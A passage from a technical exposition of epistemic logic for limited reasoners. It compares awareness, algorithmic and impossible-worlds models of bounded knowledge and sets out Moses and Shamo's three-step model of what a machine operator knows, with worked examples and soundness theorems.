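The fourth approach, due to Veikko Rantala, keeps the truth clause for knowledge but changes what can count as a world. Besides ordinary worlds, an agent may consider *impossible worlds*, where the laws of logic can fail. For each impossible world, the analyst lists the formulas that are true there, which may include both φ and ¬φ, or neither. K̂_i φ is true if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, including the impossible ones. The proof of logical omniscience then fails, because all of Γ can be true at an impossible world where φ is not, even when Γ implies φ.

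For Eve, the analyst adds a world with the same key and encrypted message, but in which Alice's number is odd. This world is arithmetically impossible, but Eve cannot tell. Since p is false there, she does not know p.

Halpern and Pucella use a similar case, where Alice does not know whether some large number is prime. Suppose the number is prime. An analyst who knows this could use a single world, where the number is prime and Alice is unaware that it is. This model has no world where the number is composite, and Alice lacks the knowledge because she cannot compute the answer. A model with impossible worlds contains both alternatives, which is closer to how the matter looks to her.

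### When the four approaches are equivalent

In one sense, all four approaches can represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of formulas and any propositionally consistent set of formulas, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list and every formula in the set is true at the actual world. So no general law about bounded knowledge holds in these models, not even that an agent who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ.

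However, as Halpern and Pucella stress, the proof depends on agents that consider no ordinary world possible. In the awareness model, the agent considers no world possible. Every formula is then trivially true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. In the impossible-worlds model, the only world the agent considers possible is an impossible one.

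Halpern and Pucella proved that the equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. This requirement doesn't affect lists and algorithms, because their definitions don't refer to the worlds the agent considers possible. But in the awareness and impossible-worlds models, there must now be a logically consistent world where everything the agent knows is true. The agent therefore cannot know both p and ¬p, whereas a faulty algorithm could return "Yes" for both. In the awareness model, an agent can know that it knows p without knowing p, if p is missing from its awareness set at the actual world, but this cannot happen in the impossible-worlds model.

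In a system of runs, the actual point is always among the points the agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella show that in this case awareness and impossible worlds again obey the same laws, those of ordinary propositional logic plus the knowledge axiom. Everything the agent knows in the bounded sense is therefore true, so neither approach can represent a driver who sees no warning light and "knows", wrongly, that the brake fluid is fine. A list or an algorithm can represent such mistakes, and Moses and Shamo chose a version of the list because they wanted to do so.

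The awareness and impossible-worlds models differ more once probability is added. Suppose the analyst assigns a probability to each world the agent considers possible, and takes the probability of a formula to be the total for the worlds where it is true. In the awareness model, p is true at every world Eve considers possible, so its probability is 1, even though she has no idea whether Alice's number is even. If the analyst uses impossible worlds and gives the odd and even alternatives equal weight, the probability is one half. But if an impossible world where both φ and ¬φ are true has positive probability, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ can add up to more than 1, because each is only required to lie between 0 and 1.

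### Deduction rules

An arbitrary algorithm may return anything, so the general definition of algorithmic knowledge has few consequences. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* obtains stronger results by requiring the algorithm to use a fixed set of deduction rules, as in Konolige's model. The agent starts from its observations, the facts it can read from its local state. These observations also determine which states it can tell apart, so they determine both kinds of knowledge, K_i and K̂_i, and a single formula can contain both operators.

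Pucella's main example is a standard model of an attacker on a network, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in 1983. Its rules for reading messages are:

- If the attacker has received a message, it has that message.
- If it has an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, it has the contents.
- If it has two messages joined together, it has each of them.

Suppose the attacker receives three messages. The first is a secret encrypted with one key, the second is the key needed to decrypt the first, itself encrypted with another key, and the third is the key needed to decrypt the second. By applying the rules repeatedly, the attacker can decrypt the second message and then the first. Without the third message, it cannot derive the secret. Other rules cover the new messages an attacker can build from the ones it has.

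A security requirement can then be written K_A ¬K̂_E s, meaning that Alice knows that Eve cannot compute that s is true. The formula uses possible-worlds knowledge for Alice, because it concerns what her information guarantees, and bounded knowledge for Eve, because it concerns what she can work out. The guarantee covers only attackers who are limited to the rules, none of which lets them decrypt a message without the key.

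Pucella showed that the laws of K̂ can be derived mechanically from the deduction rules. If checking a deduction is not too hard and the agent makes few observations at each state, deciding whether a formula about a single agent can be true is NP-complete, which is no harder than for ordinary propositional logic.

### Limits on depth

Agents may also be limited in how deeply they can reason about one another's knowledge. The *modal depth* of a formula is the largest number of nested knowledge operators it contains. "The fluid is low" has depth 0, "the mechanic knows that the fluid is low" has depth 1, and "the driver knows that the mechanic knows that the fluid is low" has depth 2. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) assigns each agent a depth at each world. An agent knows φ if it knows φ in the possible-worlds sense and its depth is at least the depth of φ. A driver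 of depth 0 can know that the fluid is low, but not that the mechanic knows it.

Bounding an agent's depth removes only one part of logical omniscience. An agent that knows "φ implies ψ" is deep enough to know ψ, so closure under consequence still holds. With depth 0, Eve still knows that Alice's number is even, because p contains no knowledge operator.

Depth matters in the muddy children puzzle. Suppose three children are muddy. Each sees two muddy foreheads and must reason: "If mine were clean, the second child would see only one muddy forehead. She would reason that if hers were clean too, the third child would see none, and would have known at once." This takes two levels of reasoning about others. Arthaud and Rinard proved that with k muddy children, a child can solve the puzzle only if its depth is at least k − 1 and it knows this. These conditions are sufficient if the child also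 knows that a second muddy child knows its own depth is at least k − 2, that the second child knows that a third knows its own depth is at least k − 3, and so on.

The children learn from public statements, and Arthaud and Rinard found it difficult to define how these affect agents of limited depth. In their model, taking in a statement of depth d uses up d levels of an agent's depth. If every agent's depth drops by d, an agent too shallow for the statement ends up knowing nothing, not even logical truths. If the rule instead leaves shallow agents as they were, they can gain information that only deeper agents should have. Arthaud and Rinard prefer a version that makes two copies of each world where the statement is true, one with the announcement and one without, and an agent too shallow for the statement cannot tell the two copies apart. This avoids both problems, but the model can grow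 exponentially with the number of announcements.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) sets a limit b on how deeply a planning agent reasons about what others know. The algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists within the limit, so trying successively larger limits will eventually find a plan if there is one. Each extra level of depth adds another exponential to the worst-case running time.

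In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) label each piece of evidence with the budgets of time, memory or energy that are enough to observe it, and define what an agent can know on a given budget. In the brake example, a driver with no time to stop would have only the light as evidence, while one with ten minutes could open the reservoir.

### What the analyst has to supply

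Even where the four approaches can represent the same knowledge, they require different work from the analyst.

| Approach | What the analyst supplies | Main difficulty | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Every formula the agent knows at each world | The analyst must settle what the agent knows before building the model | The agent's knowledge is already clear, or simple rules generate it |
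| Awareness | The formulas the agent is aware of at each world | Simple for missing concepts, but often arbitrary for limits on computation | The agent lacks a concept, or its method of reasoning does not matter |
| Algorithm | The agent's procedure and its data | The procedure may be unknown, and the results apply only to that procedure | The agent follows a known test or set of rules |
| Impossible worlds | The impossible worlds that the agent fails to rule out | It is often unclear which worlds to include | The model should show the situation as the agent sees it, especially with probabilities |

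The choice of representation depends on the question, as Halpern and Pucella's examples show. If Eve might be using one of a few known code-breaking methods, and her success depends on which one, the analyst can model each as an algorithm. If Alice has no idea what method Eve might use and cares only whether Eve has read the message, the awareness approach is simpler. The model then contains worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content and worlds where she is not, with a probability for each group.

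If Alice is unsure whether a number is prime, modelling her knowledge with an algorithm would make "knows that the number is prime" mean "knows it by this particular test". Impossible worlds avoid this, but the analyst has to decide which ones to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing the worlds by a simple condition, without checking whether each one is consistent. If Alice cares about k numbers, the model starts with 2^k worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. Only one of these is possible. A simple test then removes the worlds that Alice could easily recognise as impossible, such as any where 3 is composite. A more powerful test, representing more time to think, would remove more.

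The same method can represent someone who has not noticed that a set of rules is inconsistent. Suppose one college rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to do so. Someone might picture the possible cases by combining the conditions freely and applying the rules to each combination. In one of the resulting worlds, a woman is both a student and a faculty member, so she both may and may not play.

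## A three-step model of what an operator knows

Many people who work with complex machines supervise them. The machine does most of the work, while the operator gives it commands, watches its behavior and steps in when something goes wrong. An operator needs to know the machine's present condition, which the displays show, and how the machine can and should behave, which operators learn mainly in training. Moses and Shamo combined both kinds of knowledge in a model of bounded knowledge. Their model is a version of the list approach that uses three components to generate the list of known formulas from the operator's local state.

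### Why possible-worlds knowledge does not fit operators

Operators are far from logically omniscient. They draw few conclusions in a short time, and fewer in an emergency. They also hold false beliefs, which possible-worlds knowledge cannot represent. Moses and Shamo wanted a model that could show how a display misleads its operator.

Few researchers had used epistemic logic to model human operators. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) compares twelve groups of formal models, mostly from aviation, and only three can represent what a person knows or believes. The survey suggests that the reasons include logical omniscience, a shortage of software for checking such models, and a shortage of modelling tools that specialists in the field can understand.

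### Displayed facts, automatic conclusions and learned rules

Let h be the human operator, and let Φ be the set of basic facts in the model, such as "the landing gear is up". Φ^c contains these facts and their negations. The three components are f_h, a_h and D_h.

The function f_h takes a local state and returns the *displayed facts*, a subset of Φ^c. If a driver has just passed a 25 mph sign and the speedometer reads 40, f_h returns "the limit is 25" and "the speed is 40".

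The function a_h takes a set T of facts and adds *automatic conclusions*, which the operator draws with almost no effort. The driver sees at once that 40 is more than 25, so a_h adds "I am speeding". The function may add only members of Φ^c and never discards a fact, so T ⊆ a_h(T).

D_h is a set of *learned rules*, typically finite, which represents the operator's understanding of the machine. Each rule has the form

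p_1 ∧ p_2 ∧ … ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ,

where every p_i is in Φ^c and φ is the formula that the operator comes to know. The driver might have the rule "if I am speeding, I may get a ticket". Applying the rules to a set T gives

d_h(T) = {K̂_h p : p ∈ T} ∪ {K̂_h φ : D_h has a rule p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ with every p_i in T}.

The operator therefore knows everything in T, plus the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in T. The three components together are the operator's *epistemic setup*, Θ_h = (f_h, a_h, D_h). At local state l, the operator's bounded knowledge is the set

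Θ_h(l) = d_h(a_h(f_h(l))).

The operator applies the rules only once. Suppose the driver also has the rule "if I may get a ticket, I should slow down". This rule does not apply, because "I may get a ticket" is the conclusion of another rule and so is not in T. For the driver to know that she should slow down, the analyst has to add a direct rule from "I am speeding" to "I should slow down". Moses and Shamo chose a single round because an operator usually has to decide too quickly for long chains of reasoning.

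### Both kinds of knowledge in one model

An *epistemic system* E = (R, π, Θ_h) consists of a set of runs R, an interpretation π that says which basic facts are true, and the operator's epistemic setup. The language has an operator K_i for each agent and K̂_h for the human. K_i keeps its possible-worlds definition, while K̂_h has a truth clause of its own:

K̂_h φ is true at (r, m) if and only if the formula K̂_h φ is in Θ_h(r_h(m)).

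Here r_h(m) is the operator's local state at that point. The clause depends only on whether the formula is on the list, not on whether φ is true.

The car with the brake-fluid light shows how the two can differ. Suppose the driver has learned two rules, "if the light is on, the fluid is low" and "if the light is off, the fluid is fine". At the silent-fault world, K̂_d(the fluid is fine) is true although the fluid is low. At the normal world, the same formula is true and the fluid is fine, but K_d(the fluid is fine) is false because the driver cannot rule out a faulty light. Now suppose the driver has learned neither rule. At the warning world, K_d(the fluid is low) is true and K̂_d(the fluid is low) is false. This driver has the necessary information and needs only training.

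Bounded knowledge need not obey the introspection axioms either. The survey describes a logic built to represent a pilot who does not know the state of the aircraft and does not know that he does not know it. Possible-worlds knowledge rules this out because it obeys negative introspection. An epistemic system can represent this pilot by leaving both the fact and his ignorance of it off the list.

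### A pilot on final approach

Moses and Shamo illustrate the three steps with a pilot who is about to land. Two indicators matter. One shows whether the flaps, the movable rear edges of the wings, are fully extended, as they normally are for landing. The other shows whether the landing gear is up, moving, or down and locked. The pilot's local state is

l = (flaps not full, landing gear up).

| Step | Input | Output |
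|---|---|---|
| f_h: displayed facts | l | p_1: the flaps are not fully extended; p_2: the landing gear is up |
| a_h: automatic conclusions | p_1, p_2 | p_1, p_2 and p_3: the aircraft is not configured for landing |
| d_h: one round of rules | p_1, p_2, p_3 | K̂_h p_1, K̂_h p_2, K̂_h p_3 and K̂_h ψ |

Here ψ is "the aircraft is on final approach and not configured for it, so a go-around is needed". In a go-around, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away to prepare the aircraft properly. The last step uses the rule that on final approach the flaps must be full and the gear down and locked.

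The last step does not quite work as written, because the rule applies only on final approach and nothing in l shows that the aircraft is there. Moses and Shamo apply the rule when the aircraft is on final approach, but d_h can use only facts from the local state. An aircraft at cruising altitude also has its gear up and its flaps not fully extended, so the pilot's local state is the same in both places, and so is Θ_h(l). The pilot therefore either "knows" at cruising altitude that a go-around is needed, or does not know it on final approach, when one is needed.

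The repair is to include the missing fact, p_4: "the aircraft is on final approach", in the pilot's local state and use the rule

p_3 ∧ p_4 ⇒ K̂_h ψ.

The written rules for pilots contain a condition of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration's leaflet *Stabilized Approach Concept* advises pilots to configure the aircraft by a set distance from the airport or a set altitude, and to go around if the approach is not stable. *On Instruments Riding the Rails*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), sets the height at 1,000 feet above the airport under instrument rules and 500 feet under visual rules. Height alone does not determine whether the gear should be down, since an aircraft that has just taken off passes through the same heights with its gear up. The local state must also record that the pilot is landing, which she would remember without a display.

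The end of the example has a similar gap. Moses and Shamo say that the situation is acceptable as long as the pilot can go around, and that if she cannot, she has bounded knowledge that the state is unacceptable. But the two indicators look the same in both cases, so the local state would also need to include information showing that she cannot go around.

The example also depends on treating p_3 as an automatic conclusion. If the pilot reached p_3 by a learned rule, the go-around rule could not use it. Because the conditions of a rule are joined by "and", she would then need a separate rule for each way of being badly configured: flaps not full, gear up, and gear still moving.

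### Ten lights

The number of alternatives can be very large. Suppose an operator watches ten lights, and the machine's state is unacceptable exactly when an odd number of them are on. Let p_bad be "the current state is not acceptable". The operator sees all ten lights, so she knows p_bad in the possible-worlds sense whenever it is true. Suppose f_h returns the state of each light and a_h adds nothing. How many rules does she need to have bounded knowledge of p_bad in every bad state and never conclude it wrongly?

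Every usable rule must mention all ten lights. Suppose a rule omits the seventh light and applies to some pattern with an odd number of lights on. Switching the seventh light changes the number to even, but the rule still applies and now gives a false conclusion. A rule that mentions all ten lights applies to only one pattern. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, half have an odd number of lights on, so the operator needs 512 rules. With twenty lights she would need 524,288.

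*Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) proves the standard result that an "or" of "and"s that is true exactly when an odd number of its n inputs are true needs at least 2^(n−1) terms. Each term corresponds to a rule here.

If false alarms did not matter, two rules would be enough: "if the first light is on, the state is bad" and "if the first light is off, the state is bad". The operator would never miss a bad state, but she would also think every good state was bad.

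A second round of deduction would help much more. If the lights are divided into two groups of three and two groups of two, the operator can use the first round to work out whether each group has an odd or even number of lights on. This takes eight rules for each group of three and four for each group of two, 24 in all. In the second round, eight more rules cover the cases where an odd number of groups are odd. The total is 32 rules, none with more than four conditions.

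Xu uses the same kind of grouping to show how extra layers of "and" and "or" reduce the size of a formula or circuit for this problem. But with any fixed number of layers d, the size must still grow at least exponentially in n^(1/(d−1)), up to a constant in the exponent, where n is the number of inputs. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this bound. One round of rules amounts to two layers, so with any fixed number of rounds the number of rules eventually outgrows every power of the number of lights. An operator who goes along the row, updating "odd so far" or "even so far" at each light, needs only four more rules for each extra light, but also one more round.

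The single round therefore does not by itself limit what an operator can know. If the displayed facts settle a question, an analyst can always write one rule for each combination of displayed facts for which the answer is "yes". An operator with all 512 rules satisfies the definition, even though no one would expect a person to learn them or check them at a glance. Moses and Shamo informally assume that the set of rules is small, and the knowledge is bounded largely because of this assumption.

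The choice of a_h matters just as much. If the operator can see immediately whether the number of lights is odd, a_h adds that fact and one rule is enough. The formal definition allows this because a_h may add any basic facts. Before building the model, the analyst has to determine by experiment whether people can see this immediately.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the operator notices and understands everything on display, and that she knows every formula in Θ_h(l) from the instant she enters local state l. Moses and Shamo acknowledge that even simple inferences take time. They say they could extend the definitions to allow for this, but that the result would be cumbersome.

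The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, show why the time can matter. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the aircraft's design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A control system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving part of the tail, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately if it did so by mistake. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could set off the system. On the flights that crashed, the faulty readings also caused a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

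The aircraft had the same fault on the flight just before the first crash. That crew cut off the automatic system only after it had pushed the nose down several times, and they landed safely. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on this flight and both accident flights differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions. In the three-step model, a rule for recognising the fault would apply as soon as its conditions appeared on the displays, however many other alerts were present. The flight data record what the pilots did, so they cannot show how much of the delay came from noticing the problem, working out its cause or choosing a procedure.

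Moses and Shamo also want to separate knowledge from belief. K̂_h covers both, so the formula is the same whether the operator is right or wrong, and it does not represent degrees of confidence. The survey describes a model of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 that does include degrees of belief. That model reproduced the investigators' conclusion that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on the cockpit display. In the three-step model, an operator automatically knows every displayed fact. To represent a pilot who distrusts an instrument, the analyst would have to remove that instrument's reading from the displayed facts.

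The model also omits counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would happen if things were different. A pilot choosing how to recover from an error may ask, "If I extended the flaps now, would the aircraft slow down enough?" A learned rule applies only when its conditions are among the current facts, so it cannot be used to reason about a situation that has not happened. Adding "if p then q" to the list of known formulas does not help, because p ⇒ q is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true. Halpern and Moses had already developed a formal treatment of counterfactuals, which Moses and Shamo hoped to add.

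They also left open how to represent longer chains of deduction and how many separate inferences a person can make in a single round, which may depend on experience. Moses and Shamo suggest that a richer model could compare novices with experts, so that designers could see how well a system would work with an inexperienced operator. They also note that an operator's understanding of a machine changes with use and can come to include errors. The epistemic setup stays the same throughout every run, so it does not include a rule that an operator learns on the job unless the analyst makes what she has learned part of her local state.

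## Soundness: what the agent is said to know is true

An operator's list of bounded knowledge can contain falsehoods, because the truth clause for K̂_h checks only whether a formula is on the list. Moses and Shamo therefore put a separate condition on the three components that generate the list. An epistemic system E = (R, π, Θ_h) is *sound* if it satisfies two clauses:

- **Facts clause.** At every point (r, m), every member of a_h(f_h(r_h(m))) is true. In words, the operator's displayed facts and automatic conclusions are always correct.
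- **Rules clause.** For every learned rule p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ, the formula p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_k ⇒ φ is valid in E. In words, whenever the conditions of a rule are true, φ is true too.

The faulty brake light can violate either the facts clause or the rules clause, depending on how the analyst describes the driver. Suppose the driver treats the light as a fluid gauge, so that f_d returns "the fluid is fine" when the light is off. This displayed fact is false at the silent-fault world, so the facts clause fails. Suppose instead that f_d returns only "the light is off", and that the driver has learned the rule "if the light is off, the fluid is fine". The displayed fact is then correct at every world, but at the silent-fault world the rule's condition is true and its conclusion is false, so the rules clause fails. In both versions, the driver at the silent-fault world wrongly "knows" that the fluid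 is fine.

In the second version, better training can make the system sound. The driver could learn the rule "if the light is off, then the fluid is fine or the light is faulty", which is valid in the three-world model. She would then no longer "know" that the fluid is fine, even in the normal world, where this is true.

Soundness applies to the whole system, so a system is unsound if an agent is said to know something false at even one point. Everything on the untrained driver's list is true at the normal world, but the system is unsound because she has the same list at the silent-fault world, where some of it is false. Other logics have weaker requirements. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), for example, the knowledge axiom holds at states where the agent's information is consistent and truthful. Soundness also depends on which worlds the analyst includes. Without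 the silent-fault world, the system would be sound with either version of the driver.

### Sound bounded knowledge is possible-worlds knowledge

Soundness has a consequence that links the two kinds of knowledge in the model.

**Theorem 1.** If E is sound, then K̂_h φ ⇒ K_h φ is valid in E, for every formula φ.

*Proof.* Suppose K̂_h φ is true at (r, m). Let l be the operator's local state there, and let T = a_h(f_h(l)) be her displayed facts and automatic conclusions. Let (r′, m′) be any point she cannot distinguish from (r, m). She is in local state l there too, so T is the same. The formula K̂_h φ can be on her list for one of two reasons.

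- φ is a member of T. Then φ is true at (r′, m′) by the facts clause.
- She has a rule p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ with every p_i in T. By the facts clause, every p_i is true at (r′, m′). By the rules clause, φ is then true there as well.

So φ is true at every point that she cannot distinguish from (r, m), which means that K_h φ is true at (r, m). ∎

**Corollary 1.** If E is sound, then K̂_h φ ⇒ φ is valid in E. This follows because K_h φ implies φ.

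**Corollary 2.** If E is sound, then ¬K_h φ ⇒ ¬K̂_h φ is valid in E. This is Theorem 1 in contrapositive form.

Bounded knowledge in a sound system obeys the knowledge axiom (Corollary 1). A sound operator therefore never has both a fact and its negation on her list, since the two cannot both be true.

Corollary 2 is more useful to a designer. The designer needs only the runs, the interpretation and the operator's local states to find out whether K_h φ is true at a point; the operator's training doesn't matter. If K_h φ is false there, no sound epistemic setup puts φ on the operator's list at that point, however many rules it contains. Moses and Shamo use the corollary this way to show that the design of the Therac-25 was at fault.

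### The theorem follows from locality

The locality lemma, by which an agent knows whatever its local facts imply, gives a shorter proof of Theorem 1. The formula K̂_h φ is local to the operator because her local state alone determines her list. So if K̂_h φ ⇒ φ is valid, then K̂_h φ ⇒ K_h φ is also valid.

So Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 imply each other. The corollary also has a direct proof. If K̂_h φ is true at a point, then φ is either one of the facts in T, and so true, or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all in T, and so true.

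This argument makes no use of displayed facts, automatic conclusions or rules. It applies to any method of ascribing knowledge that has two properties:

- what it ascribes to an agent depends only on the agent's local state;
- it ascribes only truths.

No such method can ascribe more knowledge to an agent than the possible-worlds definition does, and that definition itself has both properties. In this sense, K is an upper limit on what an agent can work out.

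### A false rule that never applies

The two clauses guarantee that everything on the operator's list is true, but they demand slightly more than this. Suppose that f_d returns only whether the light is on, a_d adds nothing, and the driver has learned two rules:

- if the light is on, the fluid is low;
- if the light is faulty, the fluid is fine.

The rule about the faulty light is wrong. The light is faulty only in the silent-fault world, where the fluid is low, so the rules clause fails. But the driver never sees that the light is faulty, so she never applies the rule.

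| World | Displayed fact | Rule that applies | Bounded knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The light is off | None | The light is off |
| Warning | The light is on | If the light is on, the fluid is low | The light is on; the fluid is low |
| Silent-fault | The light is off | None | The light is off |

Everything in the last column is true. The system is unsound by definition, yet K̂_d φ ⇒ φ is valid in it, and by the locality lemma so is K̂_d φ ⇒ K_d φ. If the facts clause fails, the system contains a point where the operator knows something false, because every fact in T goes straight onto the list. If only the rules clause fails, there may be no such point, though Moses and Shamo write as if every unsound system contained one.

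An exact condition would apply to each rule only at the local states where the operator uses it. If all of a rule's conditions are in T at a local state l, its conclusion φ must be true at every point where the operator is in l. This condition and the facts clause both hold exactly when everything on the operator's list is always true.

There are still good reasons to prefer the stricter clause. One is that an engineer can check a rule about the machine against the machine's behavior, without working out what the operator sees at each moment. Another is that displays change. If the manufacturer adds a second indicator that shows when the brake light has failed, "The light is faulty" becomes a displayed fact in the silent-fault world. The driver then applies her mistaken rule there and falsely concludes that the fluid is fine, whereas before she had no opinion about it. Adding a display cannot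 cause this kind of error when a rule about basic facts satisfies the strict clause.

### Soundness of a proof system

Logicians also call proof systems sound, but in a different sense. In the usual terminology, which Pucella follows, a set of axioms and inference rules is *sound* if every formula it proves is valid (true at every state of every model in a given class), and *complete* if it proves every valid formula. The S5 axioms are sound in this sense because they hold for possible-worlds knowledge in every system of runs. The soundness of an epistemic system, by contrast, depends on what a particular machine does and what a particular operator has learned about it.

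A sound set of axioms can describe an unsound agent. In Pucella's logic, an agent reasons from its observations by fixed deduction rules, and the observations may be false. Pucella nevertheless gives sound and complete axioms for the logic, which correctly describe how the agent reasons even from false observations.

An agent's rules can be sound in its system without being laws of logic. "If the light is on, the fluid is low" is valid in the three-world model but would not be valid in a system where the light sometimes came on when the fluid was not low.

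A closer parallel is the textbook notion of a sound argument, a valid argument with true premises. The facts clause requires true premises, and the rules clause requires something like validity, but only within one system.

Deciding whether a formula about several agents' knowledge is valid in S5 is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Halpern and colleagues point out that this does not make it hard for an agent to compute whether it knows some fact in a particular situation. The agent might look up the answer in a table, for example, without proving any theorems.

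### Earlier forms of the condition

Halpern and Moses had already defined a general notion of this kind in their work on distributed systems. They wanted to prove that processors cannot reach certain states of knowledge, and for the proofs to hold under any reasonable definition of knowledge, including those that take computing power into account.

Halpern and Moses began with an *epistemic interpretation*, which assigns each processor a set of facts at every point. The processor's history must determine this set, so if its history is the same at two points, its set is too. The formula K_i φ is true at a point if φ is in processor i's set there. At this stage they read K_i φ as "i believes φ", since the set may contain falsehoods. An epistemic interpretation is a *knowledge interpretation* for a system if it makes the knowledge axiom K_i φ ⇒ φ valid in that system.

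A knowledge interpretation therefore has the two properties that the locality argument requires, if we take the processor's complete history as its local state. So if a processor knows a basic fact under any knowledge interpretation, it also knows that fact in the possible-worlds sense under the complete-history view.

Halpern and Moses's test applies to the facts that a processor ends up with, whereas the clauses for epistemic systems apply to the components that produce those facts. The driver with the unused false rule would therefore pass Halpern and Moses's test.

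Halpern and colleagues' corresponding condition for algorithmic knowledge is that an agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to φ only where K_i φ is true, and "No" only where K_i φ is false.

By the locality lemma, requiring φ to be known when the algorithm returns "Yes" is equivalent to requiring φ to be true, as the knowledge axiom does, because the algorithm's answer depends only on the agent's local state. The condition on "No" has no counterpart in an epistemic system, where a formula may be missing from an operator's list either because her information leaves the matter open or only because she has not drawn the inference. A sound algorithm may return "No" only if the agent's information leaves open the possibility that φ is false.

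Halpern and colleagues call soundness a *safety* property, which in computer science means a guarantee that something bad never happens, in this case a wrong answer. Soundness does not require the algorithm to give any definite answers, so one that always returns "?" is sound.

Another, more useful sound algorithm is based on a 1984 logic by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Suppose a formula κ summarises the information a database has received, and a user asks whether φ is true. Ideally, the database would answer "Yes" exactly when φ follows logically from κ. This problem is co-NP-complete for propositional logic, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Levesque defined a weaker notion of explicit belief. If κ and φ are both in a standard form (an "and" of "or"s), a fast test can determine whether anyone who explicitly believes κ must also explicitly believe φ. Levesque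 proved that φ follows from κ whenever the test succeeds. The database can therefore answer "Yes" if the test succeeds and "?" if it fails. Its "Yes" answers will all be correct, though it will miss some consequences.

### False assumptions that no evidence contradicts

Designers often reason from assumptions they know are not quite true. Halpern and Moses worked out when this is safe, using an example with two processors, R2 and D2. R2 sends D2 a message, which arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and neither processor can tell which.

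Suppose that R2 believes, from the moment it sends the message, that it and D2 have *common knowledge* that R2 sent it, and that D2 believes the same from the moment it receives the message. Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If the message arrives immediately, the belief is true from the start. If it takes ε seconds, R2 is wrong until the message arrives, because D2 does not yet know of it. After that, the belief is true on this interpretation. Halpern and Moses compare this interval to the "window of vulnerability" in a distributed database, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not.

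This epistemic interpretation is not a knowledge interpretation, since R2 can have a false belief. But R2 never finds this out. Halpern and Moses call an epistemic interpretation for a system R *internally knowledge consistent* if R contains a set of runs R′ such that:

- within R′, everything that the processors believe is true;
- for every processor and every point of R, there is a point of R′ at which that processor has the same history.

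In other words, whatever happens to a processor, it could be in one of the runs where all the beliefs are true.

For R2 and D2, let R′ contain the runs in which the message arrives immediately. R2 has the same history whether the message is fast or slow. If D2 receives a slow message, it has the same history as if R2 had sent the message ε seconds later and it had arrived immediately. Both conditions are therefore satisfied. They would not both be satisfied if the processors had synchronised clocks and the message included the time of sending. D2 would then see that a slow message was late, and its history would not match any run in R′.

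The same idea justifies the convenient assumption, usual in analyses of the muddy children puzzle, that all the children take in their father's announcement at once. They may actually do so at slightly different moments, but the assumption is internally knowledge consistent provided that no child ever learns otherwise. Neiger (1995) applied the idea to the design of algorithms in *Simplifying the Design of Knowledge-Based Algorithms Using Knowledge Consistency*.

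A false belief can harm an agent even if it is internally knowledge consistent. In the earlier example, the driver has learned "if the light is off, the fluid is fine", and R′ contains the runs in which the light works. Her only local states are "light on" and "light off", and both occur in R′, so her belief is internally knowledge consistent, but her brakes may still fail. The definition depends only on what the agent can observe, and in this model she cannot observe a brake failure.

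In a more detailed model, her local state would also include how the brake pedal feels. Suppose the pedal goes soft only when the fluid is low. A driver with a soft pedal and no warning light is then in a local state that never occurs in R′, so her belief is no longer internally consistent. But by then she may already be trying to stop. An analyst who relies on internal consistency therefore also has to check that acting on the false belief does no harm before the inconsistency appears.

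### Algorithms that are usually right

A second way to relax soundness is to allow a small probability of error. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) studied agents whose algorithms make random choices, such as tossing a coin. The algorithm's answer at a given state may then vary, so it is unclear whether K̂_i φ is true there. They therefore include the sequence of coin tosses as an extra input. K̂_i φ is then either true or false for each state and sequence, which makes it possible to define the probability that the algorithm returns "Yes" at a state.

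An algorithm that makes random choices can still be sound. In one example, an eavesdropper such as Eve follows the usual rules for reading messages and also guesses some keys at random. Her guesses will rarely help if there are many possible keys, but if she does extract a message this way, she really has it.

Other randomised algorithms do make mistakes. An algorithm that always answers "Yes" or "No" is *(α, β)-reliable* for φ if:

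- wherever φ is true, it answers "Yes" with probability at least α;
- wherever φ is false, it answers "Yes" with probability at most β.

For example, Michael Rabin's standard test for whether a number n is prime picks a random number smaller than n and does a quick calculation with it. If n is prime, the test always returns "Yes". If n is composite, it returns "Yes" at most half the time. The test is therefore (1, 1/2)-reliable for "n is prime". If Alice runs it ten times with independent choices and accepts n only if all ten results are "Yes", she accepts a composite n with probability at most 1/1,024.

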